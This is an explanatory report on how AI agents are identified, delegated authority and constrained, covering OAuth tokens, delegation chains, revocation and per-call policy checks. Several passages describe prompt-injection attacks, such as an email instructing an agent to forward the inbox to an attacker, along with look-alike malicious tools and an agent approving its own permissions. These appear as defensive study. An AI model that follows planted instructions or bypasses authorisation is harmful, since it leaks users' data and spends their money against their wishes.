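Selective disclosure means showing some parts of a credential and withholding the rest. One common method uses the hashes and signatures described earlier. Suppose a traveller's wallet holds a credential with her name, birth date, address and disability status. The issuer adds a different random string to each entry, hashes each result and signs the list of hashes. When the airline asks for her name, the wallet sends the signed list, the name and its random string. The airline hashes the name with the string, finds the result on the list, and can conclude that the issuer vouched for the name. The random strings prevent the airline from working out her birth date by hashing every possible date and checking for a match on the list.

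The same method can apply to a user's instructions to her agent. Flanagan imagines a traveller who needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. The airline needs a name for the ticket and perhaps a request for an aisle seat, but it doesn't need to know about the diagnosis or the interview. It needs to know that the fare is within her price limit, but not what the limit is. She has a good reason to hide the limit, because an airline that knows she will pay $400 may not offer her a seat for $310. Her agent could wait for the airline to quote a price and then give a zero-knowledge proof that it is within the limit.

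These measures protect only information that the agent does not disclose itself. If an agent types "must arrive by nine for interview" into the special requests box, it discloses the interview no matter what the credential conceals. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* readily forwarded whole emails, so agents may leak more information through their messages than through the credential.

Flanagan's objection to identifying agents goes beyond any single booking. Websites have long tracked which pages people visit, but a delegated task can also reveal what someone wants, under what constraints, and which decisions she is willing to hand over. Knowing that a woman looked at several airlines is quite different from knowing her instructions about the medical condition and the interview. If the airline, a pharmacy and a recruiter all see the same identifier, they can put the pieces together. Flanagan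 worries that this could happen even where nobody set out to identify the user, because the information that makes an agent trustworthy might be enough to link its activities. (Records of what agents do raise a similar problem, since they may contain private messages.)

*Binding Agent ID* lets users register without revealing their real names, but they can still be identified. It records the link between each user's ID and her agents on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter, so anyone can look up which agents belong to the same person. If one shop then connects that ID with a delivery address, it can link the person's name to all of her agents.

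### Separate identifiers and sealed names

The obvious solution is to give the user a different identifier for each service, so that an airline and a pharmacy comparing their customer lists would find no match for her. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) formalises this idea in a model where an identity has meaning only within a particular domain, such as one trading platform, and a user can show each domain only part of herself.

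In practice, a user can easily lose the privacy that comes from having a separate identifier for each service. Her wallet sends the same signed list of hashes every time, so services can use the list to link her activity. An issuer can avoid this by supplying many single-use copies, or by using a signature scheme such as BBS+, which lets a wallet derive a fresh proof for each service. Her agent may also have a fixed public address that all the services see. Separate identifiers hide little if she gives every shop the same payment card and delivery address, but they are still worth having, mainly where nothing needs to be paid for or delivered.

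Some disputes also require the user's name. A user who is the one complaining, as with the $2,150 ticket, will gladly identify herself, but a user whose agent has defrauded somebody probably won't. Chan and colleagues suggested that a trusted intermediary hold the name until a court asks for it, an arrangement known as identity escrow. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system of this kind, built by organisations they belong to and due to launch in the third quarter of 2026.

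The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person once, including by a face scan, and sends the State Information Center a reference number instead of a name. The Center links this number to the person's agents and gives each agent a credential showing that it belongs to some verified person. A shop sees the credential but not the name or number, and keeps a record of the agent's call. To trace the agent, a legal authority must first compel the Center to hand over the number and then compel the Ministry to look up the name. Someone who breaks into only the Ministry or only the Center therefore cannot match agents to names.

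He and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Both agencies belong to one state, and no technical barrier stops that state from ordering both to comply. The person traced gets no notice, and no overseer can currently combine the two agencies' logs to look for abuse. A victim can't trace an agent without persuading the authorities to act. As with other IDs, a criminal can get somebody else to register. They admit that the system would resist abuse better if tracing required several parties to each contribute part of a cryptographic key, though the state would probably appoint those parties too.

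They suggest escrow if companies threaten the user more than the state does, because it keeps her name from those companies. If the state is the greater threat, they suggest a wallet that she controls, although she can then refuse to identify herself when her agent has done harm. Where courts can't restrain the state, they advise against using escrow at all. The rule is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about the courts that He and colleagues decline to make for China.

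### Children, households, carers and people without papers

A fifteen-year-old would pass the owner check and any proof of personhood, yet in many countries she could later cancel many of her purchases. Requiring proof of age would warn the seller, but every adult would have to provide it too. A parent could authorise the purchase instead, but the seller would then need evidence that this adult is her parent, which a passport or driving licence usually doesn't provide.

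An agent designed for a single user suits households particularly badly. Suppose four people share a grocery account and a speaker in the kitchen. If the agent recognises only the father's face, the other three will borrow his phone or turn off the check. Enrolling all four with different authority would be better, so that the children can add things to the basket and either parent can pay. The supermarket needs to know only that the order falls within what the account allows. But the agent then has to keep some information secret within the household, such as what one person is buying for another's birthday. Since the models that Yang and colleagues tested often became worse at keeping information private as a conversation went on, software outside the model should probably hold each person's permissions.

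A strict owner check can lead a carer to impersonate the user. Suppose a man with a severe disability has a carer who orders his food and books his appointments. If the agent refuses the carer because their face doesn't match, the carer's easiest way round this is to hold the phone up to the man's face. The record will then wrongly show that the instructions came from him. This is bad for the man if the carer steals, and for an honest carer who is later accused. The carer needs their own identity and a limited authority, say groceries up to $100 a week, which ends when the job does. If the man can't grant this authority himself, a court or a legally appointed representative may have to. The disability certificate in the EU wallet wouldn't show who may act for him, and the grocer doesn't need to see it.

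Someone without official documents, such as a refugee or a person who has lost everything in a fire, may be unable to get a government-backed credential. For small purchases, a service could accept a pseudonym with a prepaid balance, since it can recover any loss from the balance without knowing the user's name. Renting a flat or opening a bank account through an agent is harder, and the user may need an organisation that knows them to vouch for them. The EU's wallet and China's system are both voluntary, but He and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to register grows as more services demand it. If every airline, landlord and pharmacy insists on a verified user, people who can't register will be able to do little through an agent, even though no law forbids them from using one.

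## How does a user pass authority to an agent, and how do others check it?

Once everyone has identified the user correctly, she still has to give her agent something it can show to a booking agency. With OAuth, this is an access token instead of her password. The token is only as good a sign of her permission as the step in which she gave that permission.

### Logging in and giving permission

Suppose the woman who wants a $400 ticket has an account with a booking agency and would like her agent to use it. OAuth involves her, the agent, the agency's booking system and an authorisation server, which asks users for permission and issues tokens. The agency or another company may run this server. The steps below follow the rules in *Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

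1. The agent asks the booking system for a flight. It has no token, so the system refuses and tells it where to find the authorisation server.
2. The agent generates a random secret and hashes it. It then opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser and sends along the hash and a list of the permissions it wants.
3. The user logs in on that page, so the agent never receives her password. She reads what the agent wants to do and agrees.
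4. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a one-time code.
5. The agent sends the server this code and the secret. The server hashes the secret, compares the result with the earlier hash and returns an access token.
6. The agent repeats its request to the booking system, this time with the token.

The secret is needed because the code passes through her browser, where another program might copy it. A thief who has the code still can't get a token without the secret, and nobody can feasibly work out the secret from its hash.

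She gives permission in the third step, which assumes that a person is at the browser. An agent that controls a browser in which she is already logged in might click "Allow" itself. South notes that such agents can bypass these controls altogether, because they use the website as she would and never need a token.

The server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent can exchange for new access tokens while the user is asleep. South and colleagues point out that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue when the user is offline. This suits an agent that watches fares overnight, but it also means that one click can give the agent access for as long as the server keeps renewing it.

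OAuth lets the booking system check what the agent may do, but doesn't necessarily identify the user. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds a way to do that. Many of the buttons for signing in to a website with a Google or Microsoft account use it. The company that checks the user's login, known as the OpenID provider, issues an ID token, a signed statement containing an identifier for her and perhaps her name and email address.

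### Three tokens for one booking

An ID token describes the user but not the agent. South and colleagues propose keeping it and adding two more tokens, one describing the agent and one recording the user's permission for the agent to act.

The user's ID token is the same as in an ordinary login, and the OpenID provider signs it. The agent-ID token may contain only a unique identifier, or it may also describe the system, its known limitations and its links to other AI systems. The user registers the agent with the OpenID provider so that others can look it up, though the agent's vendor could do this for the user in the background. The agent's owner controls the agent's secret keys.

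South and colleagues give an example of why information about an agent's limitations might be useful to a service. A doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal gives it the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text, so it makes its diagnosis without the video. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

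The delegation token is the new part, and the user signs it herself. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, the limits on what the agent may do, and an expiry time or an address where services can check whether she has withdrawn it. It can also include a summary of her goal. In ordinary OAuth, the authorisation server issues the token, and the booking system has to rely on the server to confirm that she agreed.

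Before it sells the seat, the agency checks that the ID token and the agent-ID token are valid. It then checks the user's signature on the delegation token and compares the two hashes with the tokens it received, which prevents anyone from attaching her permission to a different agent. Finally, it checks that the permission is still in force and that the order falls within its limits.

A user's signature is strong evidence of her permission, but few people have a signing key. Her phone or a wallet app would have to keep one for her and ask her before using it. If the agent's software could use the key without asking her, the agent could sign its own permission.

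### Naming the user and the agent in one token

Token exchange, which Jones and colleagues defined in an OAuth standard known as RFC 8693, does part of this without requiring the user to have a key. The agent sends the authorisation server two tokens, one for the user and one for itself. The server decides whether its policy lets this agent act for this user, and if so, it issues a new token that names both. For the flight, the contents might look like this:

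```json
{
  "iss": "agency-login",
  "aud": "agency-bookings",
  "sub": "customer-7319",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-42" },
  "exp": 1796483400,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "flight_booking",
    "seats": 1,
    "cabin": "economy",
    "refundable": true,
    "max_price_usd": 400
  }]
}
```

The "iss" field names the server that issued the token, and "aud" names the service that should accept it. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the user, here by customer number instead of name, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 15:10 UTC on 5 December 2026. The last field sets out the permission in a format from another OAuth standard, Rich Authorization Requests. The server signs all of these fields, so the agent can't change 400 to 2150 without invalidating the signature.

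When a token contains both "sub" and "act", the agency's log can record that an agent placed the order and for whom. But token exchange can also produce a token without "act", and the agent then appears to be the user again. Installing token exchange therefore doesn't necessarily stop impersonation.

The detailed limits can also be lost when the system issues a credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail in general, which the mail service accepts for any message. Similarly, if the authorisation server left out the last field and issued a general permission to book flights, the $2,150 order would pass. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang require, in simplified form, that E ⊆ P, where E is the set of effects that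 the credentials and checks allow and P is the set the user approved.

Including the limits also shows the agency that she would pay $400. To avoid this, the server could wait for a quote and issue a token for that exact fare, though this takes another exchange of messages.

If the token is a bearer token, a thief could use it until 15:10. To prevent this, the server can tie the token to the agent's public key, and the booking system can require every request to include a fresh signature made with the matching secret key. One OAuth method for this is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP).

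### Verifiable credentials as an alternative

These tokens all depend on a company that runs a login service. The user could instead give her agent a verifiable credential, which doesn't depend on one. South and colleagues compare the two approaches and favour combining them.

Verifiable credentials are better for privacy than tokens from a login provider. They allow selective disclosure, and the issuer doesn't need to know where the user shows them. A login provider often learns where its tokens are used. The Model Context Protocol, for instance, requires an agent to name the service it wants to use whenever it requests a token, so an authorisation server that handled many shops could compile a list of those the user visits.

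Tokens from a provider are easier to revoke than verifiable credentials. An access token usually expires soon, and the provider can refuse to issue the next one. A verifiable credential may last much longer, and an airline that checks one offline won't know that the issuer has withdrawn it unless the airline also consults a list of withdrawn credentials. South and colleagues say that verifiable credentials need more work to match what OpenID Connect already offers for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting them to one service.

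OpenID Connect is also easier to adopt, because most online services can use existing software for it. South and colleagues suggest putting a verifiable credential with more details about the agent inside an ordinary agent-ID token. This seems the most realistic way to introduce verifiable credentials, because a shop that can only process ordinary tokens could ignore the credential.

### Passing on less at each step

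In the flight example, the task passes from the user's agent to the agency's and then to the airline's. If each one simply forwarded the token it had received, the airline's agent would end up with everything the first agent had, perhaps including access to the user's calendar. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, points out that a prompt injection or a model's mistake could then use this surplus authority. Each agent should therefore pass on no more than the next one needs, which engineers call attenuation. For the flight, it might work like this:

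| Who holds the authority | What they may do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Anything her accounts allow | No fixed limit |
| Her agent | Read her calendar, search for flights, and book one refundable economy seat for at most $400 | 60 minutes |
| The agency's agent | Search for flights and book one refundable economy seat for at most $400 | 20 minutes |
| The airline's agent | Book one refundable economy seat on flight 118 for at most $385 | 5 minutes |

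Token exchange can produce such a chain if each agent asks an authorisation server for a narrower token. This keeps control in one place, but every step has to wait for the server. The token can list the earlier agents in its "act" field, although Niyikiza notes that these entries are only informational when a service decides whether to allow a request. The airline can see which agents were involved, but it can't tell from the token alone that each of them passed on no more authority than it had.

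With attenuating tokens, an agent can make the narrower token itself, without contacting a server. An older design, called macaroons, does this with HMAC, a kind of hash that takes a secret key as well as a message. The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and computes a tag for the original token:

*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, original token)

The user's agent adds a price limit by using this tag as the key for the next one, and the agency's agent then adds a flight number in the same way:

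*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "at most $400")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "flight 118 only")

Each agent passes on the restrictions and the latest tag, but not the earlier tags. To remove the price limit, the agency's agent would need *t*₀, which it can't feasibly work out from *t*₁. A service that knows *k* can recompute the tags in order and check that the last one matches. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) notes the drawback that every service that checks macaroons must hold the key used to make them. An airline that could verify the agency's macaroons could also forge them.

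Public-key signatures avoid this problem. In Niyikiza's design, a trusted issuer signs the first token, which contains the limits and the public key of the user's agent. The user's agent then writes a narrower token for the agency's agent, includes that agent's public key and a hash of the first token, and signs it. The agency's agent does the same for the airline's agent, which signs its request with its own secret key and sends it to the airline's booking system with the whole chain of tokens.

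The booking system begins with the issuer's public key and works down the chain. For each new token, it checks that the holder of the previous token signed it, that the hash matches, and that it expires no later and allows nothing more than the previous token. It also checks that the chain has not exceeded the maximum number of steps. If the agency's agent had written $2,150 into its token, the system would compare this with the $400 in the previous token and reject the chain.

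The system needs a rule for this comparison that it can apply without judgement. Niyikiza requires the names of tools to match exactly and defines how to compare the limits on each argument, so $385 is acceptable under a limit of $400. But if the agency calls the operation "book_flight" and the airline calls it "issue_ticket", the comparison fails even though both names mean the same thing, so the companies would have to agree on a vocabulary first.

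Making a narrower token also doesn't cancel the wider one. On the OAuth mailing list, Neil (2026) asked what would stop an agent near the end of the chain from sending an earlier token back to one of the agents above it. The final signature stops the airline's agent from using an earlier token at the booking system, because the agent may have a copy of the token but doesn't have the matching secret key. An agent that accepts tokens from other agents without requiring this signature would still be vulnerable.

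Even a valid delegation chain can't enforce a limit on what several agents do in total. Zhou and Zhang consider an agent with permission to buy one item, which delegates the purchase to two other agents. Each buys the one item it is allowed to buy, so the user ends up with two. To prevent this, an agent must reserve the purchase in a shared record before making it. The record has to check what remains and reserve it in a single step, or both agents could reserve the same item. The record also has to be online, so the agents lose some of the independence that attenuating tokens were supposed to give them.

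### From one organisation to another

An airline can verify a chain only if it has the first issuer's public key and a reason to trust that key. Within a company, the IT department can arrange both. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an Internet-Draft that describes the problem without proposing a solution, separates getting a stranger's key from knowing whose it is. An issuer can publish its key where anyone can get it, but someone still has to confirm that the key belongs to the company named as its owner. No protocol can remove this step entirely, though it may be needed only once, because the company can use its old key to vouch for a new one.

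Identity chaining is a practical option for organisations that already trust each other. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) explains how it combines token exchange with another OAuth standard. The agency's agent asks the agency's authorisation server for a short-lived grant meant for the airline. The agent presents this grant to the airline's authorisation server, which checks it and issues a token for the airline's booking system. The booking system then needs to recognise only tokens from the airline's own server. In a related draft, the agency's server first removes internal details that the airline does not need to see.

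The airline's authorisation server still has to trust the agency's. That is reasonable for two companies that have done business for ten years, but less so for a shop that receives an agent from a provider it has never heard of. Reece wants services to be able to check authority from unfamiliar organisations without a prior agreement and without contacting the other organisation each time. Contacting it would slow down the booking and reveal where the agent is shopping.

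The airline also has to check the user's rights separately from the agent's. Suppose the agency's agent can cancel any booking made through the agency. A user might persuade it to cancel a stranger's booking, which the user couldn't cancel directly. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. The airline should check both that the agent is allowed to cancel bookings and that this booking belongs to the user it acts for. It also needs assurance that no agent that handled the request has replaced that user's identity with someone else's.

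As of August 2026, Reece found no widely deployed mechanism that met all these needs and also supported revocation and records from several organisations. Even such a mechanism would prove little about an agent that also had the user's password, because the agent could present a $400 grant to one service and then log in elsewhere as the user. Reece therefore assumes that the grant is the agent's only way to reach the resource, and leaves it to the operators of agents and services to ensure this.

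### Withdrawing permission

Suppose that at 15:04 the user withdraws the permission that was due to expire at 15:10. How soon the withdrawal takes effect depends on how the services check tokens. If the booking system checks each token with the authorisation server, it will refuse the next request, but it can't sell anything when that server is down. If it checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will keep accepting the token until 15:10.

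As a compromise, a service can download a list of revoked tokens at regular intervals. An airline that did so every three minutes could keep accepting the token until about 15:07. Reece argues that this delay should have a known limit, and that a service should be able to refuse requests when its list is too old. For a chain, the airline also has to check the list for every token in the chain, because the user may have revoked only the first one. South described revocation in such chains as largely unsolved in 2025, since there was no clear way to notify agents that had made their own tokens offline.

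The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets a login provider notify services of changes, for example when someone's session has ended. The main specification for such access signals leaves many choices to the companies that implement it. According to DeCock, a common profile that narrows these choices was due for a vote in September and October 2026. South also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, because an agent can do a lot of damage in six minutes.

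When an agent serves many users and one withdraws her permission, it should lose access to her account but continue to serve everyone else. Zhou and Zhang's VERA system treats delegations as links in a network. It removes the link that the user has revoked, but the agent can still reach a shared agent as long as another valid path leads there. Shutting down an agent permanently takes more than revoking a delegation. South recommends that a company delete the agent's identity, notify every service that recognised it, and transfer or shut down whatever it owned, because an agent that is still registered could give an attacker a way back in.

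Revocation can't reverse what sub-agents have already done. If the agency's agent is still comparing fares at 15:04, its next request should fail. If it has already sent the order to the airline, somebody has to ask the airline to cancel it. The agents may also have kept copies of the user's data, and nobody can recall data they have sent to another company.

Sometimes nobody knows whether an action has gone through. Suppose the agency's agent ordered the ticket at 15:03 and the connection failed before the airline replied. Revoking the agent's permission prevents it from trying again, but doesn't show whether the user has a ticket. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the order and asking the airline what happened. Ordinary software puts the same reference number on each attempt so the airline can recognise a duplicate. This is less reliable with an AI agent, which may respond to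 the failure by choosing another flight or splitting the booking in two. The airline would then have no reason to treat the new order as a duplicate.

### What is in use and what is still a proposal

South's October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation mainly recommends extending existing practice to agents. Developers should use open standards such as OAuth 2.1 rather than invent their own, and services where security matters should never admit anonymous agents. An agent should have as little access as possible, in keeping with the permissions of the people who will see its output. Companies should automate how they create and remove agents, as many do with staff accounts, keep records of agents' actions and be ready to adopt new standards. South also advises companies to leave permission decisions to a dedicated server rather than have each tool apply its own rules.

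The Model Context Protocol has been moving towards what South recommends. Its first version had no authentication, but it added an OAuth 2.1 framework in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the rules of 28 July 2026, a server must reject any token that was not meant for it, and must not pass an agent's token on to another service. A booking agency's server that needs to contact the airline must therefore get a separate token. South noted in 2025 that the protocol had not fully standardised how a server does this. If the agent needs more access than its token allows, the server can tell it which permission is missing, and the agent can ask the user for it.

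The July rules also discourage automatic registration, in which any program could obtain an identifier. South had criticised this method because it left no link to an accountable person or company. The preferred method is now for a maker to publish its agent's details at a web address the maker controls, where the authorisation server can look them up.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July changes as clarifications of established practice. Authorisation is still optional, and the rules don't apply to tools that run on the user's own computer and communicate with the agent directly. In August, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol acknowledged that their system assumes a person approves access in a browser, while more and more agents work when the user isn't present. Their roadmap of 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026) adds that existing servers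 rely on long-lived refresh tokens and on API keys (fixed passwords for programs) that users paste in. It lists DPoP, separate identities for agents and token exchange as future work. The next release, originally planned for December 2026, is now due on 30 March 2027.

A more complete option for employers is an enterprise extension to the Model Context Protocol that lets a company's login system decide which servers its staff can reach. Each employee logs in only once, and permission comes from the employer's policy rather than from a separate click for each server. Okta (2026), which sells such login systems, lists Ramp, Webflow and HubSpot among the customers in a beta programme with Anthropic's Claude. The protocol's maintainers now consider the extension stable, but it uses an IETF draft that was still unfinished in March, when the draft's editor said it was close to a last call for comments,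 according to the working group's minutes (IETF, 2026).

| Mechanism | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth access tokens and OpenID Connect login | In everyday use |
| Token exchange with "sub" and "act" | A published standard that some commercial software supports |
| The Model Context Protocol's OAuth rules | Published, but optional |
| Employer-managed access to its servers | A stable extension that companies have begun to adopt |
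| Identity chaining between organisations | Approval from the IETF's steering group in summer 2026 |
| A delegation token that the user signs | A research proposal |
| Attenuating tokens for AI agents | Drafts by individuals, with no IETF endorsement |

DeCock mentions a count of more than 70 individual drafts for the IETF's OAuth working group alone, and IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record a participant's complaint that there was too much for one person to read. The OAuth group revised its charter in June 2026 to include agents that act for users, according to IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026). Some contributors would rather build on existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose contributors include staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, describes how to apply or extend those standards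 instead of defining new protocols.

At a meeting in Vienna in July, participants considered whether to form another group to work on communication between agents. The draft IETF (2026) minutes record a show of hands of 154 to 51 in favour, but only 38 people thought the proposed scope was correct, and 124 did not. One participant worried that agents would have to pass around very complicated authorisation information, and that nobody had shown how to handle it safely. Another pointed out that an audit is useful only if someone can still identify who was responsible for the agent after sessions end and credentials expire. This participant asked whether the group would work on the problem or assume that somebody else was.

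## How are an agent's limits set, and do user approvals enforce them?

Even a token that every service can verify shows only what an agent may do, not whether the user wanted a particular action. The user states a goal, and the agent chooses the steps. Zhou and Zhang point out that the plan is often incomplete when the user gives permission, because the agent discovers some of the steps along the way. For example, halfway through booking a flight, the agent may learn that the airline wants a passport number. It can then ask the user for the number or search their email for a scan of the passport. Both lead to the same booking, but permission for one doesn't necessarily cover the other.

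Somebody else may also be influencing which steps the agent chooses.

### How a stranger uses someone else's permission

In the confused deputy problem, named in 1988, a program has authority from one party and uses it to do what another party asks. This happened when a traveller persuaded an agency's agent to cancel a stranger's booking.

Prompt injection can turn a user's own agent into a confused deputy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that reads its user's recent emails to post a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of the emails, written by Eve, contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The agent follows it, and Eve gets the inbox without stealing a password or token. The agent then posts the summary, so the user sees the result she asked for and may notice nothing.

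This is a failure of authorisation as well as of the model. The agent's token is valid and covers sending mail, so the mail service accepts the message. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a server can't distinguish between two actions if the token's scope permits both. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that, by default, they controlled which tools an agent had but didn't check whether it was authorised to make each call.

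An agent that never acted on anything it read would avoid the attack, but it would be much less useful. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user had told the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email, so the email was supposed to determine what it did next. Zhou and Zhang suggest deciding which choices each source may influence. If the user has allowed the agent to write to Alice, a company directory may supply her address, but a line in a document can't add Bob as a recipient, because the document's writer has no authority to do that. An airline's website may supply the price of a seat, but it can't raise the user's limit from $400 to $2,500.

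Even when a system restricts the form of a source's answer, it has to check whether that source is entitled to give it. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks whether a draft may leave the company and accepts only "yes" or "no". A "yes" from a source without that authority can still release the whole document.

### What ordinary code can check

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources. A task limit specifies what the agent may do, such as drafting a financial report. A resource limit specifies what it may use or change, such as a folder, a database or a website. Each partly constrains the other. For example, an agent without access to the accounts can't draft much of a financial report, whatever its instructions.

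The paper argues that ordinary code should enforce the resource limits. A system can list its folders and databases, group them and mark each one as readable, writable or closed. A conventional program can then apply these rules consistently, and an auditor can compare today's rules with last month's. Limits written in plain language are much less dependable, because people disagree about what counts as "sensitive data" and two instructions may conflict in a case that nobody foresaw. A model that interprets its own limits can also be persuaded to ignore them, just as it can be persuaded to skip an identity check.

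Plain language still has a use in drafting the rules, since few people want to write them in code:

1. The user writes that the agent may read and change the Project Alpha folders, but not the financial ones.
2. A language model turns this into rules that name particular folders.
3. The user reviews the rules, corrects them if necessary and approves them.

After that, the enforcement code applies the rules without input from the model. Even if somebody tricks the agent, it can't access a folder that the rules block.

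This is a good argument about enforcement, but the drafting step is weaker. In South and colleagues' example, the model blocks a folder called "financials2023". It might miss one called "Q3 forecast", and so might a user skimming a list of sixty folders. South and colleagues leave it to future work to test how reliably models translate such instructions. They also acknowledge that formal rules can become very long, have to change from one system to the next, and describe open-ended tasks poorly.

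Resource limits alone would not have prevented the $2,150 ticket, because the agent was supposed to use the booking site and the card, and the error was in the details of its order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists several levels at which a system can restrict an agent: which tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the call, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. The price limit is a restriction on the details of the call.

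### Turning the $400 ticket into rules

For the flight, the limits listed in the user's token could become this rule:

```
allow book_flight when
    seats == 1
    and cabin == "economy"
    and refundable == true
    and total_price_usd <= 400
otherwise refuse
```

A program can evaluate this without judgement, but somebody must first decide what the terms mean. The $400 might or might not include taxes, a suitcase and the card fee. A fare may count as refundable even if the airline keeps $75 or pays the refund as a voucher. The user may never have thought about either question. One reasonable reading is that the price means everything the airline charges to the card, and "refundable" means the card is refunded in full.

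The values also have to come from a reliable source. If the booking tool takes only a flight number and a fare code, the call contains no price to compare with $400. If the agent fills in the price, an attacker who influences the agent could get it to enter $390 and order the $2,150 seat. The check needs the price from the airline's quote or, failing that, from the charge to the card. More generally, Zhou and Zhang point out that applying a rule correctly doesn't help if the program has a wrong description of what the tool does. They suggest a written "effect contract" for each tool that lists the data it may access, where it may send the data and what it may change. Somebody would have to keep these contracts up to date, because a tool can start sending data to another company without any change to its name or inputs.

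Suppose the user also asks for "nothing too exhausting", since she has a job interview the next morning. The model could translate this as at most one stop, no departure before 7:00 and no layover longer than three hours. These rules would reject a direct flight at 6:50 that she would gladly take, and accept one with a layover of two hours and fifty minutes that lands at one in the morning. More rules would fix these two cases but probably misjudge other flights. What she means depends on how the options compare, and she may not know which she prefers until she sees them. It seems better to leave this wish in the agent's instructions, where no one relies on it for safety, or to show her the itinerary before the agent pays.

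One alternative is to derive the rules from the user's request. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues describe a system in which giving the agent a task authorises only the operations that the task implies, such as "transfer $100 to Bob" rather than money transfers in general. *Beyond OAuth*, which also describes PAuth, reports that the system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call, both on a standard set of tests and with a separate agent that used the OpenClaw software.

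These are perfect scores, but Surapani and colleagues warn that a request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for more than the user intended. "Find me a cheap flight" can be read in many ways, whereas "Transfer $100 to Bob" has one obvious reading.

### Checking every call

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, checks each tool call against a list of rules like the one above. A language model writes the first version of the list from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. A conventional program then compares each call's tool name and details with the rules, and refuses any call that no rule allows.

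The rules may have to change as the agent learns more. After each step, the model can propose a new version, which a solver (a program that settles logical questions) compares with the old one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the current rules *P* allow, and *A*(*P*′) the set that the proposed rules *P*′ allow. If

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't, and the system adopts them automatically. Otherwise they need approval. Once the agent has learned that the user's Slack name is "alice", a rule that limits messages to that name is narrower and takes effect at once. A rule that lets the agent send email is wider, so Eve's message can't add it silently, even if it has completely fooled the model.

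Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which the data contain planted instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, which has ten other scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. According to their charts, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools that the task didn't seem to need, stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work.

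Most failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two kinds apart without knowing in advance which to trust.

The improvement was large partly because GPT-4o was easy to attack successfully. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without a defence and 0.5% with Progent. That is still a relative reduction of more than 90%, so the check seems worth having even with better models.

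Shi and colleagues also left out two travel attacks, in which planted text steered the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that somebody who controls a hotel's listing could change the information in it instead, and that even a person couldn't detect this. That fairly describes what Progent can do, but a traveller would still care. An airline could plant a sentence that makes the agent choose its $395 fare over a competitor's $310 one, and the order would comply with every rule.

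### Fitting permissions to a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permissions that services already offer through OAuth, such as Google's permission to read a calendar. The agent submits its plan before acting. MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan, asks the user for any she hasn't already granted, and blocks calls that need any other permission. It also holds the user's real credentials, so the agent never receives them.

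Finding the smallest set is an optimisation problem. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the system requests permission *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c*ᵥ be the number of operations that *v* allows. The system minimises

Σ *c*ᵥ *x*ᵥ

on the condition that at least one requested permission covers each operation in the plan.

Picking the narrowest permission for each operation doesn't always give an agent the least access overall. In a made-up example, an agent has to read an event and list the user's calendars. Permission A covers reading events and seeing guest lists. Permission B covers listing calendars and reading their settings. Permission C covers reading events, listing calendars and looking up free times. A is the narrowest permission for reading the event, and B is the narrowest for listing the calendars, but together they allow four operations, while C alone allows three. Such overlap between permissions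 is common in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations could be authorised in more than one way.

Counting operations treats them all as equally serious, so permission to delete a mailbox may count for no more than permission to read one label. Zhu and colleagues note that developers can use a different measure, but perhaps no measure can settle whether guest lists are more private than free times. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its best answer is the only one. If it isn't, the user might reasonably want to choose.

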